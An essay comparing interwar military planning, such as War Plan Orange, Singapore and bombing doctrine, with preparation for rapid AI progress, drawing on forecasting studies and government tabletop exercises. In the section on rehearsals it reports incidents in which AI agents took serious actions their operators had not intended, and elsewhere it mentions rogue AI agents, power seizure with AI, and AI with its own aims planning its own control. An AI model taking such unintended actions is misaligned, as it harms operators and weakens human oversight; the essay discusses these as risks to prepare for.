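| German mobile forces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Won in 1940, unready for a long war |
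| Rainbow plans | Several | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One fitted the war |
| Singapore base | Yes | Few | Relief date only | No | No | Fell |
| French methodical battle | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Slowly | Failed |
| British night bombing | From the mid-1930s | No | No | In theory | Partly | Missed its targets |
| American daylight bombing | No | Few | No | In theory | Partly | Heavy losses until escorts came |
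| Mobilization Day plans | No | No | Little | No | Yes | Mostly unused |

Whether officers tested their plans is a much better sign of good preparation than whether they had a specific opponent in mind, since most planners had one. In five of the six preparations that did well, officers ran at least some tests that their plans could have failed. In the five that did badly, they ran few or none.

Using revision as a test separates good planning from bad perfectly, which is suspicious because hindsight affects how we judge each revision. Anyone who knows that Singapore fell will tend to see its changing relief dates as evasion and the changing route in War Plan Orange as learning. The difference is real, since only the Orange planners rewrote the rest of their plan, but it would have been less obvious in 1935.

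Singapore is the clearest exception to the advice about specific enemies. The British correctly identified Japan as the enemy twenty years in advance, but their plan also depended on Germany and Italy remaining peaceful. A staff that studies one opponent closely can easily overlook what others will do.

The Rainbow plans did well without any trials. They took few resources to draft, and nobody had to build anything that suited only one of them. German mobile forces had almost every good feature in the table, but their exercises tested how to win battles, not how to supply an army in Russia for years. Good exercises in one part of an organization also don't show that the other parts are sound. The US Navy ran useful carrier exercises while its torpedoes were unreliable.

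Even a good exercise leaves out most of war. Murray cites the historian Michael Howard, who compared officers in peacetime to surgeons who spend twenty or thirty years reading books and practising on rubber dummies before they operate again. A successful exercise is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in war, but a failed one is much stronger evidence that it won't, because a method that breaks down among friendly umpires will seldom work better in combat.

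### Planning for forecasts to fail

Murray's standard is being less wrong than the opponent and then adapting faster. Only the second part was useful before the war, because nobody in 1935 could measure how wrong Japanese or German planners were. Speed of adaptation was easier to see. The minister could have asked how long each service took to change a manual or a piece of equipment after a bad exercise. The Marines had a new unit for unloading supplies within about six months of the exercise at New River. Jones's account of the carrier battles shows how much even a well-prepared navy still had to learn in 1942.

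Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, goes further in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), arguing that defence planners should expect their long-range forecasts to be wrong and buy equipment accordingly. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts and found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts. Timing is especially hard to predict. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, but bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

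Danzig thinks better forecasting will not close the gap, because each good answer leads officials to ask for a more exact one. A security adviser who learns that a country will build nuclear weapons will want to know when, how many and how reliable they will be. Planning for several scenarios helps, but any small set of them is arbitrary. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The rise of the futurists*, likewise warn of the dangers of using fictional scenarios to predict what new technology will do.

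Danzig recommends deciding faster while putting off choices that can wait, and building factories that can switch products. He also wants equipment that its users can adapt, more short-lived equipment, and competition between different approaches. He contrasts the F-22, a fighter designed for a narrow mission, with the B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box" that has carried weapons its designers could not have imagined. The interwar carrier was similarly adaptable, and *Saratoga* flew biplanes in 1929 and Hellcats in 1944. Harold Stark's 1940 memorandum sensibly put off a choice, and the Navy gained from competition between two landing craft designs.

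Danzig and Murray seem to disagree about the value of planning against a specific enemy, but Murray is thinking mainly about how officers learn, and Danzig about what they buy. From the 1960s the Pentagon judged most of its spending against a Soviet invasion of western Europe and assumed that forces able to meet it could handle anything easier. Danzig says one result was the M-1, an excellent tank for fighting other tanks in Germany but too heavy for most bridges in poorer countries. A staff can follow both writers by testing its ideas against one demanding opponent and avoiding purchases that would be useless against any other. For example, the long-range submarines and supply ships that the US Navy wanted for a war with Japan would have helped in almost any distant war.

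Danzig's argument has two weaknesses. First, he warns that Winston Churchill looks like a great forecaster because people remember his successes and forget his failures, but his own list of forecasts that the Pentagon got wrong has the opposite bias because it leaves out the successes. Tetlock's study avoids this bias, but it barely covers facts that change slowly, such as distance and imports, which the Orange planners got right for thirty years. Second, bases and battleships take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have neither when war comes.

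### Questions to ask about a plan

| Question | Warning sign | Interwar example |
|---|---|---|
| What exact problem must this solve, and against whom? | The imagined opponent resembles the planners' own country | American targeting theory |
| What else has to go right? | The plan needs other rivals to stay quiet | Singapore |
| What result would show that it is wrong? | Umpires cancel losses, or every trial is a success | Japan's Midway game |
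| Who is free to report a failure? | Critics need permission to publish | The French army after 1936 |
| What has changed since the first version? | Dates and charts change while the main assumption stays | Mobilization Day |
| What would still be useful if the forecast were wrong? | It pays off in only one future | British burial forms |
| Who can stop it? | Planners doubt it but lack the power to cancel it | The Philippine garrison |
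| How quickly does anyone fix a known fault? | The same complaint appears in report after report | British bomber navigation |

Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer about a commitment that people cannot get out of may matter more than all the good ones. War Plan Orange does well on most of these questions, but that did not help the soldiers on Bataan, whose mission no one in the military could cancel.

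Planners who know the questions in advance can prepare reassuring answers, but they will find it harder to invent records. A minister could ask for the report on the last exercise that went badly, the date of the change that followed, and the name of the officer who proposed that change. It would be a good sign if the officer had since been promoted.

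## What the record offers to preparation for AI-driven upheaval

A minister in 1935 could assume that ships, aircraft and trained officers would still matter when war came. People preparing for very rapid AI progress can't be as sure that their work will stay useful, because new technology might make it obsolete within months, or AI systems might later do it better and faster. They have to ask which future problems, if any, they can usefully work on now.

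### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that there are many. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that an AI model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so companies can run about 25 times as many AI "researchers" each year as the year before. This makes little difference while AI does only a small part of research. But if AI came to contribute as much as all human researchers, total research effort would grow about 13-fold in the following year. Technology would speed up by less than that, because many experiments take time, but they expect a century of progress in less than ten years.

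To show what this would be like, the paper compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The speedup would be uneven, because people would not think or learn ten times as fast and many institutions would keep their old timetables. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

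One reply is to make sure that superintelligent AI does what people intend and then let it solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending much more now on searching for drugs by hand. But they think a problem cannot wait if it will arrive before AI can deal with it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later.

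Some opportunities also close early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the politicians who govern during an intelligence explosion may take office before it starts. Other bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but the winner would have no reason to share afterwards. Finally, early work can make AI useful sooner, for instance by changing rules that keep civil servants from using the best models on sensitive subjects.

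Because people in 1925 could not have foreseen most of the next century's problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer measures that improve decisions in general or seem good in many possible futures. They add that much of this preparation has little downside if nobody ever needs it. That is true of training officials, as it was of gas masks, but less so of their suggestion to start the intelligence explosion sooner so that its fastest phase is slower. If they are wrong about how the explosion would unfold, starting it sooner would only leave less time for other preparation.

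They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. American planners used such signals twice. In May 1940 they decided to mobilize if Germany and Italy captured the British or the French fleet, which nobody could have missed. The industrial plans were to take effect when war was declared, but factories had begun mobilizing long before then. The proposed AI trigger is more like the declaration of war, because automation is gradual and companies could argue for months about whether it had reached half.

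### A search for earlier examples

If early work on distant dangers can succeed, there should be past cases in which it did. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without widespread concern among scientists, experience of similar problems or feedback on their efforts. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and rated each from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. Two of these, how many years in advance people acted and how little feedback they had, carried more than two-thirds of the total weight.

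Korzekwa found no clear example, though six cases seemed worth a closer look. The average score was 5.6. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that misuse of penicillin could produce resistant bacteria scored highest at 7.11, just below the 7.24 for the survey's reference case, the physicist Leo Szilard. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission, and in 1936 persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret.

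Even Szilard is a disputed example of foresight. MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, hired Jonah Sinick to examine past attempts to plan decades ahead. Sinick thought Szilard's prediction was fairly obvious, since anything that releases a huge amount of concentrated energy can be a weapon. He also thought a Jewish refugee from the Nazis needed little foresight to try to keep such a weapon from them.

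The table applies the survey's scale and weights to two interwar cases. It is only an illustration, and the ratings are rough. A high rating means that a case resembles early work on AI risk as pessimists describe it, whether or not the work succeeded.

| Criterion | Weight | War Plan Orange | British casualty forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Severity of the threat | 2 | 8 | 8 |
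| Novelty | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Little concern among experts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity of the prediction | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Useful only against this threat | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Little feedback | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Weighted average | | 6.8 | 7.5 |

The casualty forecasts score higher than Szilard, although they overstated deaths about twentyfold. Of the two, they also had less feedback, which fits the view that feedback was a major difference between good and bad interwar planning. But the scores are sensitive to how years in advance are counted. The ratings use the time from 1906 and 1924 to the actual fighting, whereas the survey question is about how far off people expected the threat to be. American officers often thought war with Japan could come at any time, and with an expected lead of zero, Orange's score falls from 6.8 to 3.5.

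Korzekwa was surprised by how much feedback people had. On the scale above, the cases averaged 3.8 for lack of feedback, and none scored more than 7. The Swiss, for example, prepared a mountain stronghold in case of invasion and could learn which weapons worked by watching other countries fight. Korzekwa suggests that feedback may be common, in which case people working on AI will probably get it too, or that AI may be a rare exception because people might not get another chance after the first serious failure.

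### Lead time and the direction of technology

The interwar planners had about twenty years to prepare, though they did not know it. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that an intelligence explosion might well begin within a decade. With a shorter lead, anything slow to build, such as a treaty or a new agency, is less likely to be ready in time. The shorter lead also makes forecasting easier, because people are preparing for later versions of systems they can already use, much as officers in 1918 had seen early tanks and carriers.

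Even so, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

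| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
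| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

One wrong judgment could account for most of the misses in the table. Todd says progress sped up in 2024 and many people expected it to return to the older, slower trend. If it had, the superforecasters would have looked more accurate. Forecasts for a single year did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 per cent. But the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

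British officials predicted far too many deaths by extending a simple calculation, while AI forecasters who extended a simple trend did better than most. This may be because forecasters can check the AI trend against new models every few months, whereas the officials kept the same casualty rate for more than a decade.

Forecasts about society are much weaker. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not. Todd notes one exception, that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The Orange planners similarly judged distance and imports better than Japan's reasons for attacking.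 So the known direction of technology helps people preparing for AI predict what systems will be able to do much more than what governments will do about it.

### Opponents and rehearsals

Most of the better interwar planners had a particular enemy in mind. People preparing for AI have several possible enemies, including criminals, rival states and the AI systems themselves. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) four times ran an exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. The players' responses differed incompatibly depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, and many doubted that the country could respond effectively at all to a rogue agent. The lack of a named opponent is a disadvantage in preparing for AI, although it may also prevent the mistake the British made over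 Singapore.

The best news for AI preparation is that rehearsal is possible. Navies could not fight a small war in the Pacific to test their plans, but researchers can test each new model before and after its release. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Britain's minister for AI (Narayan, 2026) reported government tests showing that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The minister also described incidents that summer in which AI agents, working on tasks people had set them, took serious actions their operators had not intended. These incidents gave warning, as firing live torpedoes in peacetime could have done for the US Navy, but they do not show how a much more capable system would behave.

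Governments have also begun to rehearse their own reactions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the governments lost most of their leverage. The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. British hospital planners were in much the same position in the 1930s, when they doubted the casualty figures but had only the Air Ministry to ask.

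Exercises like these test officials and procedures, but the scenario's writers decide what the AI can do. A mistaken assumption about AI would affect the result, just as an error in the Naval War College's rule book did. The European project reported one session per country, whereas the US Navy held 21 Fleet Problems and used the results in its games.

Contingency plans are at an early stage. China's emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security among its concerns, according to The Strategist. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the U.S. Secretary of Defense to set up a committee to study where AI is heading and its risks. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are making their own plans for a public revolt against them. As the Mobilization Day planners found, a list of dangers or a committee is still a long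 way from a tested plan.

### Speed and time to correct errors

The British took about five and a half years to turn the radio trial at Daventry into a working air defence. If technology had advanced ten times as fast while officers worked at their usual pace, bombers would have changed in that time as much as they normally would in 55 years, roughly the gap between the Wright brothers' first aeroplane and the B-52. A defence designed for the bombers of 1935 would have been useless long before it was finished.

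Speed is therefore the most serious difference, and it makes preparing for AI harder. Governments are already slow compared with current AI progress. The American committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, a little over 13 months after the law passed. At the rate Narayan gave, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete would grow about sixfold in that period.

The time available to correct errors depends partly on how fast events move, but also on surviving the first mistake. The Americans lost the Philippines and much of their battle fleet, but still had years to recover because an ocean protected them and their factories were intact. They corrected many of the mistakes of Tarawa within ten weeks. Poland was defeated before it could correct its mistakes. Some AI mistakes would be easy to fix, since a company can withdraw or retrain a faulty model much faster than a navy can replace its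 torpedoes. But it cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and no one could easily undo a seizure of power. The wartime record of correcting errors gives little reassurance about mistakes like these.

### Whether AI can do the planning

People preparing now have an advantage that interwar officers lacked, because AI can help them plan, while no carrier or tank could help an officer write a better war plan. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters, which used to be much worse than the best humans, now equal or beat them on ordinary forecasting questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a claim made a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, after AI agents took five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that a study finding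 AI level with superforecasters left out their normal practice of discussing and updating forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so neither is neutral.

Besides ordinary forecasts, planners need estimates like the one Harold Stark had to make in 1940 of what would happen if the United States fought Japan first and Britain then collapsed. Alexander calls such questions conditional and lists them among the things AI forecasters have yet to master. They are hard to score because most of the conditions never come true. Leaders may also ignore good advice, as Japan's did in 1941 when students at the Total War Research Institute correctly forecast defeat. And if officials worry that an AI system has aims of its own, they can't simply trust its plan for keeping it under control.

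### The case against the comparison

A sceptic can say that people chose the interwar years because they already knew a great war followed, which makes preparing for one look wise. Someone who wants to discourage preparation could choose the steam-powered navies of the late nineteenth century instead. A commenter on JonahS's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) points out that those navies treated the ram as a main weapon for some 30 years, but it sank very few enemy ships and caused several accidents among their own. Even the interwar cases can support almost any advice. War Plan Orange seems to be evidence for studying one opponent over many years, but Singapore seems to be evidence against it.

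In the same discussion, Carl Shulman commented on a list of historical cases that Sinick, who wrote the post, had helped draw up. Shulman said many of the cases were famous because someone had been right or had made a difference. He thought this made the share of successes in the list "almost meaningless", though systematic differences between successes and failures might still be interesting. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong. Shulman seems right about the share, and the same objection applies to AI Impacts' survey, whose leads came from internet searches, friends and a reward for suggestions.

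Fisher and Severini (2025) raise a broader objection in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different views of how technology and history develop, and that technical knowledge cannot settle the disagreement. Someone who compares today with 1925 has usually already decided that an upheaval is coming, so the comparison can't serve as evidence for it.

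This objection does not undermine the narrower comparisons. Bomber crews' failure to find their targets at night shows the risk of relying on untested methods, whatever anyone believes about AI. But even a correct forecast can lead to bad advice. Sinick's work for MIRI included Svante Arrhenius, who worked out more than a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Arrhenius expected the warming to benefit humanity, so anyone who acted on his whole forecast might have burned coal faster.

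To guard against choosing cases that fit a conclusion, MIRI committed before Sinick began to publishing its entire correspondence with him, including the cases that led nowhere. It published its first findings after only a few cases and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions.
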